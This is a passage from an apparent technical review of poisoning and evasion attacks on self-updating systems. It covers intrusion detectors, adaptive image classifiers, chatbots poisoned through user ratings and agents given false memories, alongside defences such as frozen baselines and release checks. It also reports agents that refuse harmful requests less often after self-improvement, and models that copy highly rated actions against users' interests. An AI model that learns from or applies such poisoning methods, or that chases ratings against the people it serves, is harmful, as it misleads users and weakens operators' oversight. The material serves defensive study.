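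The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short series of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. It rebuilds them accurately only if they follow patterns it has learned. If the rebuilt readings differ from the real ones by more than a threshold, usually 0.2 in these experiments, the detector raises an alert. The plant's readings were scaled so that 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest values in the training data.

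The detector periodically retrains on new data that raised no alert and part of its old data. To save time, Kravchik and Shabtai instead retrained it after each addition of poisoned data and kept all the earlier training data. When they retrained it on a fixed number of samples chosen at random from the old and new data, the attacker needed more poisoned data, but the overall findings stayed the same.

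The attacker knows the detector's weights, training method and retraining schedule, and can make a sensor report any value. But the controller and the detector receive the same value, so the attacker can't send a false value to the controller and a normal one to the detector. Some earlier studies of evasion let the attacker do this. In this study, the attack counts as successful only if the detector accepts the final false reading and still raises no false alarms on genuine data.

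Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to find poisoning data. The interpolation algorithm starts with a series of readings that the detector accepts and tries a new series halfway between that one and the final attack. If the new series triggers an alert, the algorithm takes a shorter step. If not, the new series joins the training data, the detector retrains, and the algorithm continues from the new series. It stops when the detector accepts the final attack or the steps become too small to matter.

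The back-gradient algorithm calculates which small change to the poison would do most to make the retrained detector accept the final attack. This is difficult because the poison affects the detector through many small changes to its weights, and the intermediate weights aren't stored. The algorithm recovers them by running the training backwards, undoing one weight change at a time and adding up how much the poison contributed to each. On overlapping series of readings, one round took about 67 seconds, compared with just over one second for interpolation.

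Both algorithms worked to some extent on artificial signals, mainly smooth waves between −1 and 1 with a little random noise. When the detector processed a whole wave at once, the attacker could hide a false change of up to 0.4, twice the alert threshold. But reaching 0.4 took more poison samples than there were original training samples. Larger changes always triggered an alert, either on the poison samples or on genuine data.

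Industrial detectors usually process short, overlapping stretches of data instead. In that set-up, the result depended on which part of the wave the attacker changed. The back-gradient algorithm could hide fairly large changes at the bottom of the wave or on its slope, but neither algorithm could hide any significant change at the top, where the false reading went above the highest normal value. Attackers usually want changes at the top most, because they make the controller react.

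The main test used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain 51 measurements per second from seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, but couldn't hide any of them at full strength.

They then weakened the attacks, and four of the ten could get past the detector when it watched only the falsified sensor and one related measurement. The sizes in the table are on the detector's scale.

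| False reading | Original size | Largest size that passed | Poison series needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-stage tank appears to drain slowly | 0.893 | 0.551 | 2 |
| Fourth-stage tank appears low | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0 |
| First-stage tank appears too full | 0.582 | 0.41 | 1 |
| First-stage tank appears dangerously low | 1.213 | 0.41 | 1 |

The attack on the fourth-stage tank needed no poisoning because the weakened reading was already below the alert threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped this attack. Against the other three attacks, Kravchik and Shabtai added two more related measurements to the detector, such as the state of a valve and a pump. Those attacks then failed even at a size of 0.25.

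### Why linked measurements may help

The water level in a tank rises only when more water flows in than out. If an attacker falsifies only the level reading, it no longer matches the flow meter's correct reading. To hide the attack, the attacker must get the detector to learn that this mismatch is normal, and the detector must still reconstruct genuine readings accurately.

A simple model shows how these requirements conflict. Suppose two readings are always equal in normal operation, and the detector has learned the straight line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). It alerts on any point more than 0.2 from the line. When the true readings are (1, 1), an attacker who controls the first sensor can report 1 − d, which gives the point (1 − d, 1). This point is about 0.71d from the line, so the attacker can lower the reading by up to 0.28 without poisoning the detector.

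Poisoning can tilt the line toward the false readings. But if the line turns around (0, 0) by more than about 8 degrees, the honest point (1, 1) is more than 0.2 from the line and triggers a false alarm. At that limit the line runs through (0.6, 0.8), and the attacker can lower the reading by up to 0.5 without triggering an alarm. Even a slow attack can't hide a report of 0 when the true value is 1, because that would require a larger tilt.

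With four equal readings instead of two, the most the attacker can hide falls from 0.5 to about 0.44. The extra measurements made a much bigger difference in the plant experiment, so this simple model explains only part of the result. The model also leaves out time. Each reading appears in several overlapping series, so a false value has to fit with the readings before and after it as well as with other sensors.

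Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small size of their network may also have helped protect the detector. The network had enough parameters to learn how the readings depend on each other, but perhaps too few to learn a separate exception for the attack. A larger network might accept the false reading without making mistakes on genuine ones. If so, the detector's security depended as much on the small model as on the physics of the plant.

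Physical laws have also helped to protect network coordinates. Vivaldi moves computers' coordinates as if springs connected them, so the coordinates of honest computers should follow Newton's laws of motion. Other researchers checked position reports against these fixed laws instead of recent behaviour, because an attacker can change what a filter has learned by sending it data. On PlanetLab, their check defended against the frog-boiling attack even when 30% of the computers were attackers.

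### Limits of the plant experiment

Kravchik and Shabtai gave the attacker several advantages. The training set was only ten times as long as the attack, and a larger one would have required more poison. The attacker also knew everything about the detector and could test many versions of the poison before using any. The full attacks still failed, which is fairly good evidence of this detector's robustness.

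However, the attacker in the experiment could falsify readings only from the sensors involved in the original attack. Someone who controlled the level sensor, the flow meter and the valve signal could send false readings that agreed with each other, and the experiment doesn't show how the detector would perform against them.

Kravchik and Shabtai left out five other SWaT attacks with falsified sensors because the normal behaviour of those sensors changed between the training and test periods, so the detector modelled them poorly. Leaving them out was reasonable for a controlled test, but such changes are the reason for retraining a detector. A sensor whose normal behaviour is shifting may also be the easiest one to poison.

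The results also depend on two search algorithms. Kravchik and Shabtai note that the back-gradient search can get stuck at a local optimum, so another method might find poison that theirs missed. They worked from recordings and recommend a test in a real plant. Their algorithms were too slow to use against a running plant, which is an obstacle for attackers unless someone finds a faster method.

### Retraining can spoil an evasion attack

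Retraining helped the attacker in all the attacks described so far. But it can also hinder evasion, because an input disguised to evade one model may be detected once the model changes.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on three intrusion detectors. Two were neural networks, and the third was a linear support vector machine, which separates harmless from malicious traffic with a flat boundary. They retrained each detector daily for three days on a random sample of all the labelled traffic up to that point. The sample included older data so that the detectors wouldn't forget what they had learned.

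The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and used three standard gradient methods to disguise the test traffic. The researchers tested the disguised traffic on that model and on the models from the next two days. The table shows the share of traffic that each detector classified correctly under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
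|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

All three recovered most of their accuracy after one retraining, although their new training data contained no disguised traffic. But overall accuracy somewhat understates the remaining risk. The standard neural network caught nearly all malicious traffic before the attack, only half on the day of the attack, 89.6% the next day, and about 86% after two days. At that last rate, an intruder who can try ten times would probably get through at least once.

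The protection depends on how much retraining changes the model. For a linear detector, the most effective disguise moves the input in the direction opposite to the weight vector. If retraining rotates that vector by an angle θ without changing its length, the same disguise keeps a fraction cos θ of its effect. A 16-degree rotation removes only 4% of the effect, and removing half takes 60 degrees. The support vector machine went from missing all the disguised attacks to missing practically none, so either its boundary moved a great deal in one day or the disguises had only just crossed it. A detector whose weights barely change overnight may benefit much less.

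The detectors also learned from labelled traffic, so the attacks they missed were not labelled as normal in the next day's training data. The company's detector has no labels and treats any theft it misses as normal traffic, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining would protect the company in the same way.

There were other simplifications. The attacker directly changed the numbers describing each connection, and some of those changes may not be possible in real traffic. The attacker never updated their knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that an attacker would have to repeat the work after every update, and that outsiders usually can't see a detector's output. One proposed workaround is to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but they consider this slow and unreliable. However, an intruder who listens to the same traffic as the detector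 could train a new copy of it every night.

Some disguises, such as padding packets with random bytes, require no knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on this method, though padding works inconsistently and can even make an attack easier to detect. They also warn that an updated model can miss an input that the old one caught.

### What separated the failures from the successes

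The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but setting the poisoning attacks side by side suggests some likely ones.

| Experiment | Amount of poison | Control over each record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues, PCA | Volume up 5% a week for three weeks | All links on the attacked path | 50% chance of evasion |
| Chan-Tin and colleagues, first filter | Reports from 5% of computers | Reported position and error | Typical error above 50% |
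| BAE Systems, HMMPayl | Median 4.2% of the training set | The whole record | Chosen attacks accepted |
| BAE Systems, McPAD | No set limit | The whole record | Little success |
| *Can't Boil This Frog*, plant detector | No set limit | The falsified sensor, out of two to four measurements | No full-strength attack accepted |

The coordinate filter, HMMPayl and the plant detector all learned only from data that they had accepted, but only the plant detector withstood attack, so rejecting suspicious data before training doesn't explain the difference. Such filtering limits how far the model can move in each step but not how far it can move in total, unless something else constrains it.

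In the plant, genuine readings from other sensors protected the detector. The attacker could add more poisoned data than there was original training data, but each poisoned record also contained measurements that they couldn't change. The detector in the backbone network also used many linked measurements, but these gave little protection because chaff on a path changes all of its links together, as a real flood would. The number of linked measurements therefore seems to matter less than whether the attacker can falsify them consistently. McPAD is an exception, since it resisted poisoning even though the attacker controlled the whole record.

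Poisoning also works better when the target attack is close to normal data. The weakened plant attacks that passed needed at most two series of poison, while the full-strength versions failed. The web attacks in Kloft and Laskov's experiment were all close to the boundary of normal traffic, which helps explain why they needed so little poison. A detector that resists large physical changes may still be vulnerable to an attack that already looks almost normal.

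The company's intruder has the same advantages as the attacker in the HMMPayl test, because they choose the time, size and destination of every upload from the infected laptop. The company could reduce this control by adding a measurement that the laptop can't falsify, such as the database server's record of how much data it sent to each machine. A laptop that receives forty gigabytes from the customer database and then uploads forty gigabytes would stand out, even if weeks of filler had made large uploads look normal. But the intruder could also request a little more from the database each night, and the new measurement would then drift along with the first.

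## Attack experiments on models that learn from inputs, feedback and memory

Intrusion detectors usually discard data that look too unusual, so an attacker has to shift the detector in small steps. Many other self-adapting systems learn from whatever they receive, so an attacker can change them all at once. Most of the experiments on image classifiers, chatbots and software agents test this abrupt poisoning. They show that many systems besides intrusion detectors are vulnerable, but most of them are not evidence that gradual attacks work.

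### How an image classifier adapts during use

An image classifier trained on clear photographs makes many more mistakes in fog or snow. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier to the unlabelled images it receives in use. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) list autonomous driving and medical diagnosis among the technique's applications.

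Many classifiers contain normalisation layers, which take each internal measurement of an image, subtract a mean and divide by the typical spread. The mean originally comes from the training images. Fog changes the measurements, so an adaptive classifier can update the mean after every batch of new images:

new mean = (1 − p) × old mean + p × batch mean.

If p is 0.1 and the old mean is 0, one batch with a mean of 1 moves the old mean to 0.1, a second such batch moves it to 0.19, and ten in total move it to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. One of the methods that Cong and colleagues attacked starts with p at around 0.1 and lowers it toward a fixed minimum as more images arrive.

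A shift of this size can change a decision. Suppose an ordinary image has a measurement of 0.3. Subtracting a mean of 0 leaves 0.3, which a ReLU unit passes on. If the mean is 0.65 instead, the result is −0.35 and the unit outputs zero, so the later layers receive different input for the same image.

The formula is the average-out rule from Kloft and Laskov's detector, with p in place of 1/n. Their detector accepts only points inside its ball, but this rule accepts any batch, so an attacker could move the mean to 0.65 by sending ten batches with a mean of 1 or a single batch with a mean of 6.5. Honest images move the mean back at the same rate, so ten honest batches with a mean of 0 would reduce it from 0.65 to about 0.23.

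### Early attacks on adaptive classifiers

Some methods use only the current batch's mean, which amounts to setting p to 1. Suppose that in a batch of 200 images, 190 have a measurement of 0 and ten have a measurement of 20. The batch mean is 1, so the ten images have shifted the measurement for the other 190.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used this weakness to make a classifier mislabel images that the attacker had not altered. When malicious images made up 5% of a batch, the classifier gave another user's image the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time. The test used ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. The attack was abrupt, taking effect within the same batch. The attacker knew the model's current weights and could see every other image in the batch,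 which would normally require insider access.

Cong and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not see the target model's weights or answers but had data similar to its training data. The attacker trained a substitute classifier on those data and used it to design the poisoned images. Ten poisoned images lowered one classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. This attack was abrupt too, because all the poison arrived before any honest images. When poison made up a tenth of the data, accuracy fell by only about six percentage points.

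### Attackers with less access

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the original model, which is often public, but not its current weights, and can't see other users' images or send all the poisoned images in advance. To follow the model as it changes, the attacker trains a private copy to match the live model's answers to the poisoned images.

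Other assumptions still favoured the attacker, who supplied half the images and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is nearly ten times the limit of 8/255 that Wu and colleagues give as an example. The table shows the share of honest images that five adaptive classifiers got wrong on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially degraded pictures. A classifier that never adapted got 43.8% wrong.

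| Adaptation method | Error with no attack | Error under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

TENT learns from every image, adjusting the model to make its predictions more confident whether or not they are right. In one attack experiment, it did far worse than a classifier that never adapted, so switching off adaptation would have protected users. On ImageNet-C, switching it off would have harmed them, because even the strongest attack only raised TENT's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, compared with 82.1% for an unadapted classifier.

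CoTTA and ROID barely moved on the small pictures. CoTTA uses a slowly changing average of its past weights to guide its updates, and ROID keeps mixing in the weights of the original model. Slow averaging only delays a patient attacker. If p in the formula above were 0.001 instead of 0.1, ten batches with a mean of 1 would move the mean only to 0.01, but a thousand would move it to 0.63. Mixing in the original model limits how far the attacker can move the mean. If p is 0.1 and the system moves the mean a tenth of the way back to its original value after every batch, the mean never rises above about 0.47, however many malicious batches arrive.

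Su and colleagues also added protections one at a time to a simple method like TENT. Its worst error under their two main attacks fell from 73.9% to 46.2% when it skipped images with uncertain predictions. The error fell to 24.0% when the method also had to make consistent predictions for altered versions of the same image, and to 20.2% when slow averaging was added. They did not design a new attack against the full combination, so an attacker who studied it might cause a higher error.

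The attack worked about equally well whether the attacker spread the poison evenly or concentrated it in a short period. TENT's error was 73.9% in the first case and 74.9% in the second. Neither version started with mild poison and strengthened it over time, so the experiment covers repeated poisoning during use but not a gradual-drift attack.

*R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that comes closer to gradual drift. The attacker submits labelled images, notes which ones from a chosen class the model gets wrong, and submits those again in later rounds. Because the model trains on its own predictions, each repeat reinforces the mistake a little. The attacker needs no access to the weights or to other users' images. The damage builds up over many updates, but the attacker aims to make the model collapse, which an operator who checks its accuracy should notice.

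*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) introduces an attack that is harder to notice, because it makes the model misclassify only images carrying a particular trigger. Other predictions look normal, so a company that tracked average accuracy would probably miss it. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems, in which many devices adapt a shared model to their own users.

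### Changing a chatbot with thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies that run chatbots often let users rate the answers and later train the model on those ratings. A user can't write the training text directly, because the model produces every answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could still teach the model a falsehood that it would repeat to everyone.

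The attacker writes a prompt that leads the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a good rating when the false one appears. The randomness matters because the attacker couldn't reward a false statement that the model never produced, and training could hardly increase the likelihood of one it always produced. The attacker also includes the question that other users might ask, so that the model learns to connect the false answer with that question.

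The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open seven-billion-parameter model. The training method makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. The researchers trained on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, in a single run that took less than an hour.

One false claim was about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, which is about what guessing would give, or in 65% when the attacker's prompts had included the question. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

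The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 10% to 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and false financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach. After 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions left out a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows.

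They also repeated the experiment with another common training method and describe the effects as comparable. But they report 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers, well below the main results. The attack may depend on the training method more than they suggest.

The provider's honest ratings gave little protection. In the test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline in about a third of questions before any poisoning, and in 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, honest data would limit an attacker with a 1% share to an expected shift of about 0.01 radii. Hillel and colleagues think the honest ratings had little effect here because they concerned other subjects, such as recipes, and so didn't correct false claims about the stock market.

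All the malicious ratings went into one training run, so the poisoning was abrupt. If a provider trained each new model from the previous one and measured the penalty relative to that previous model, small permitted changes could gradually add up, as they do for the linear detector with a nightly limit. Hillel and colleagues did not test this. They used simulated logs, and a commercial provider may filter ratings in ways they could not examine.

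### Changing an agent without changing its weights

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. Many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this with two operations. After session t, the memory becomes

M(t) = U(M(t − 1), record of session t),

where U is whatever procedure the system uses to extract, merge and store information. At the start of a session, the agent looks up the parts of M(t − 1) that seem relevant to the new request and adds them to what the model reads.

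The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the weights, the request and the retrieved memories. Suppose the company's analysts use an agent to investigate alerts. On Monday it reports a large upload from the infected laptop as suspicious. On Tuesday it reads a document in which the intruder has written that uploads from this laptop are approved backups, and it stores this claim in memory as a fact. On Wednesday it retrieves the memory and dismisses the same alert. The weights are the same on all three days, and an engineer who tested the model with an empty memory would get Monday's answer every time.

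A proof about the weights has the same limit, because retrieved memories are part of the input. A proof that covers only small changes to one request with no memories attached doesn't apply to Wednesday's input. The update rule, U, can change the agent's behaviour after every session without training.

### Planting a false memory

*InjecMEM* (2026) tests an attack by someone who has one interaction with an agent and can neither read nor edit its memory. The attacker's text has two parts, which together make the agent retrieve the text when someone later asks about a chosen topic and then give the answer the attacker wants. On MemoryOS, a memory system for agents, the attack had a retrieval success rate of up to 35.4% and an attack success rate of up to 76.6%. A memory can't influence an answer unless the agent retrieves it, so the two rates must count different things, and 76.6% may not be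 the share of all questions on the topic that went wrong.

The attack still worked after the agent had stored additional harmless memories, and it left questions on other topics largely unaffected. In a detector with a fixed window, a poison point eventually drops out or gets averaged away, but a stored memory can have its full effect whenever someone asks a relevant question, for as long as the system keeps it. The attack needed only one interaction, so it was abrupt rather than gradual.

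*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines an earlier attack that planted memories using only ordinary requests. Its designers claimed to have planted the memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in more than 70% of attacks on most datasets. According to the 2026 paper, they tested the attack largely in idealised conditions, and filters designed to catch harmful text had not stopped it because each planted memory looked plausible and harmless.

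*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents perform better on long tasks when they store and retrieve memories more readily, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection cover this threat only partly.

### Harmful change without an attacker

An agent can also become less safe through its ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by storing experience, writing tools, rearranging their own workflow or retraining. Only retraining changes the model's weights.

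In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them in its input. The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a success. Telling it to treat the summaries as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

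An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories about what users want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the ratings those actions had received, and gave them to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models did this without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the percentage doesn't measure how often agents learn such lessons in practice.

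They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so the earlier tests gave no warning. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds please customers. This one event seems to have been enough to cause the drop in safety, though the size of the drop is uncertain because each test had only ten requests.

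Changes to an agent's working steps had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let an automatic search rearrange an agent's procedure for writing code, which began as a single attempt at each task. The search settled on making three attempts and choosing the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new procedure looked harmless and the model making each attempt had not changed. If the agent refuses each attempt independently 36.3% of the time, and the final step picks any attempt that isn't a refusal, all three attempts will be refusals 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the measured figure.

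Tools that agents write can carry a mistake from one task to the next. Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second called for a similar tool where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent left out a check when using it. Testing the model before the first task would not have covered the tool.

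The researchers observed a gradual decline in safety only with retraining. They had two versions of a model set themselves programming problems and learn from solving them for 200 steps, and tested both for safety every ten steps. Safety fell steadily, even though the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. A single test before release would miss this kind of slow drift, but no attacker was directing it here. For one retrained model, a further round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below the level before retraining.

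## Tests of defences against gradual drift

Suppose the average volume of nightly uploads, which the company's detector monitors, starts to rise by 0.05 standard deviations a day. An intruder may be sending filler, or the design team may be sending larger files. If both produce the same numbers, no alarm that uses only those numbers can tell them apart. The company needs outside information, for example from a colleague who knows that the design team has a new project.

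### Moving and frozen baselines

An alarm can at least show that something has changed, but whether it detects gradual drift depends on its baseline. Suppose the daily average of uploads rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the alarm goes off when that average is 0.5 standard deviations above the baseline. If the baseline is the previous seven days, those days were lower by 0.05 to 0.35, or 0.2 on average. The gap therefore stays at 0.2 and never triggers the alarm, even after a hundred days, when uploads have risen by five standard deviations. If the baseline is a frozen reference model, the gap reaches 0.5 after ten days and the alarm goes off. Honest growth at the same rate would trigger it on the same day.

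A longer moving window helps only a little. With a window of w days, the gap settles at 0.05 × (w + 1)/2, so the window must be at least 19 days long for the gap to reach 0.5. An attacker who slows to 0.02 a day can escape any window shorter than 49 days, whereas the frozen comparison detects this slower rise after 25 days.

Staff eventually have to update the frozen reference, because honest traffic changes. Each time the alarm goes off, someone must decide whether to approve a newer reference. If staff approve every update, the attacker can still move the baseline any distance in steps of 0.5.

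*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) analyses which changes in data escape detection under different methods of comparison. The analysis assumes an ideal detector with unlimited data, which raises an alarm at any difference between two windows of time. A change can escape this detector only if the two windows in every pair it compares have the same average mix of data.

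| Baseline for the latest window | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| The window just before it, of equal length | Patterns that repeat once per window |
| All earlier data | Changes that end before the first comparison, if later data match the earlier average |
| A fixed early window | Patterns that repeat once per latest window and have the same average as the fixed one |

All of these ideal detectors catch a steady rise. The seven-day comparison above misses it because a real alarm needs a limit, such as 0.5, to keep noise from setting it off.

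Repeating patterns are a different problem, which a frozen baseline doesn't fully solve. Suppose large uploads were spread evenly over the week in the baseline month, and an intruder moves them all to Sunday nights without changing the total. Every seven-day window contains the same mix as the baseline, so the comparison shows no change. A second comparison with a five-day window would reveal the move, because a pattern can escape both only if it repeats every seven days and every five days, and therefore every day. Hinder and colleagues prove that, in general, a combination of detectors misses only changes that all of them miss.

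Experiments with five detectors on five kinds of artificial data stream matched the theory in all but one of the 25 combinations. Another test used a blind spot to help find a leak in a water network, where pressure varies with the day of the week. Comparing one-day windows flagged weekends, while comparing one-week windows ignored the weekly pattern and mainly flagged the leak.

### Filtering the training data

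Real traffic used to train a detector often already contains attacks. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues clean the training data by dividing it into small slices, training a "micro-model" on each, and having the micro-models vote on which data look like attacks. If an attack occurs on only one day, it contaminates only that day's micro-model, and the others can vote to remove it. They report that this made the training data significantly cleaner, and the method works with any kind of anomaly detector.

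A gradual attack contaminates many slices. Suppose the company trains one micro-model per night, and each accepts any upload within one gigabyte of that night's volume. An upload enters the training data if at least 15 of the last 29 models accept it. An intruder who adds a gigabyte a night will fail, because only the latest model accepts the new volume. But if the intruder adds 60 megabytes a night, each upload is at most 0.9 gigabytes above the volume on any of the last 15 nights, so it always passes. Raising the volume from one gigabyte to forty would take 650 nights. The vote slows the attacker down a great deal but doesn't limit how far the volume can eventually rise.

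Cretu and colleagues also combine models from different networks to protect against attackers who target a single site. The intruder in the company's network has no influence over models trained elsewhere. However, normal traffic differs between companies, so those models may reject some of this company's legitimate data.

Another kind of filter measures how new data affect the detector. The company could train one model with the day's traffic and one without it, test both on connections that people have checked, and discard the traffic if it lowers accuracy by more than half a percentage point. This doubles the amount of training, and small losses can still add up. If each day's traffic lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, ten days of it would pass the filter and lower accuracy by four points. Comparing each new model with a frozen reference model instead would stop the decline on the second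 day. Even then, the filter would not show whether the detector had become worse at catching thefts unlike any in the checked set.

### Capping sources and delaying updates

A cap on how much training data each machine can supply relies on outside information about who sent the traffic. Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, an intruder whose machine supplies at most 1% of the data can expect to move the centre by about 0.01 radii. With ten infected machines, the figure rises to 0.11. The cap therefore works poorly on the open internet, where one attacker can use thousands of addresses. It also discards legitimate data from busy machines such as the backup server, so the detector may learn too little about their traffic and raise false alarms on it.

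The company could also wait before it trains on new data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure poisoning by time, because the number of poison points is a poor measure of the attacker's effort when extra points are easy to add. An attack's earliness is how long before a prediction it began, and its duration is how long the poisoning lasted. A model is robust up to an earliness of, say, thirty days if no attack that began within the last thirty days can change its prediction.

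A delay gives this guarantee directly. If the company trains only on traffic that is at least thirty days old, more recent poison can't have affected the model. Older poison can still get through, so the delay is useful mainly if the company learns something about the traffic in the meantime. With malware, it often would. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite research showing that antivirus products may take 20 or 30 days to settle on a label for a new threat.

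Training a detector on older data leaves it outdated. Ceschin and colleagues report that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. If uploads rise by 0.05 standard deviations a day for legitimate reasons, training data that are thirty days old will be 1.5 standard deviations behind.

### Release checks, rollback and review

Before releasing a retrained detector, the company can run a fixed set of known attacks against it. The set could include the same theft at 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 gigabytes, and the engineers can record the smallest that triggers an alert. If the reference model catches the three-gigabyte theft and tonight's model misses it, the engineers learn that the threshold has risen, long before it is high enough for the forty-gigabyte theft to succeed. This check is easy to run but, like a proof about known thefts, covers only the thefts on its list.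 Legitimate growth in uploads can also make the detector fail the check, and the company then has to choose between missing larger thefts and investigating more false alarms.

When a check fails, the company can restore an earlier version, but it has to go back far enough to undo the drift. In the opening example, the alarm goes off after ten days, and restoring the previous night's version would undo only a tenth of the shift. Engineers would have to restore the reference model and then remove the suspect traffic from the training window so that the next retraining doesn't bring the shift back. They would also lose ten days of legitimate updates. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will could force repeated rollbacks and keep the detector out of date.

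An analyst can investigate before anyone restores the old version, by reading the record of planned changes or phoning the laptop's owner, neither of which the detector can do. But analysts have time for only a few cases, so the company needs a way to choose which ones to send them.

One way to choose which uploads to investigate is to look for disagreement between different models. The company could run one detector that retrains nightly, one that retrains monthly and one that never retrains, and investigate uploads that only the nightly one accepts. But three detectors can produce up to three times as many false alarms if any one of them can raise an alert. Different models may also miss the same attacks, so Hoffman expects more from models that use different kinds of data. Hoffman gives the example of Project Blackfin, in which the security company F-Secure aims to have several models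 each cover a different aspect of a network.

### When the drift alarm is the target

Many systems use a drift alarm to decide when to retrain or which cases to show an analyst, so an attacker may try to manipulate the alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes three ways fake drift can do harm. It can make the system adapt to false data when nothing has really changed, slow or cancel adaptation during a real change, and waste the time of people who label unusual cases.

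Korycki and Krawczyk simulated two types of attack on twelve data streams of one million to 9.6 million examples each, including records of network intrusions and botnet attacks. In one, they mislabelled 5% to 25% of the examples, chosen at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns, each made up of 250 consistent examples. They tested five standard drift detectors, each used to determine when a classifier should adapt.

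As the share of wrong labels grew, the classifier often performed close to random guessing. With the false patterns, it ended up doing worse than random guessing, although even 100 patterns contain only 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of the smallest streams.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own drift detector did best on all twelve streams. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the data and detects drift from changes in the trend of its reconstruction errors. During training it limits the influence of extreme examples, which helped most against wrong labels, and ignores inputs that look corrupted, which helped most against false patterns. The size of the advantage is hard to judge from their summary measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, because lower values are better by its formula, but they treat higher values as better in their tables.

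The approach assumes that attacks make up a small part of the data and may come and go, while real changes become more common over time. An attacker could imitate a real change by slowly increasing the share of poisoned data. The experiments did not include an adaptive attack against the new detector.

In a short paper from August 2026, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. In their set-up, analysts inspect the 500 files that the drift detector ranks as most unusual and block any malware among them. On one dataset, those 500 are about 8% of a month's 6,212 files. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500.

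The attacker knows 10% of the original training data and builds substitute models from it to search for a single set of changes that will disguise any malicious file. The changes may only increase a file's feature values, so that the malware still works, and on one dataset only 17 of 2,381 features can change. To poison the system, the attacker adds the same changes to harmless files. Analysts correctly label these files as harmless, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the changes with harmless software.

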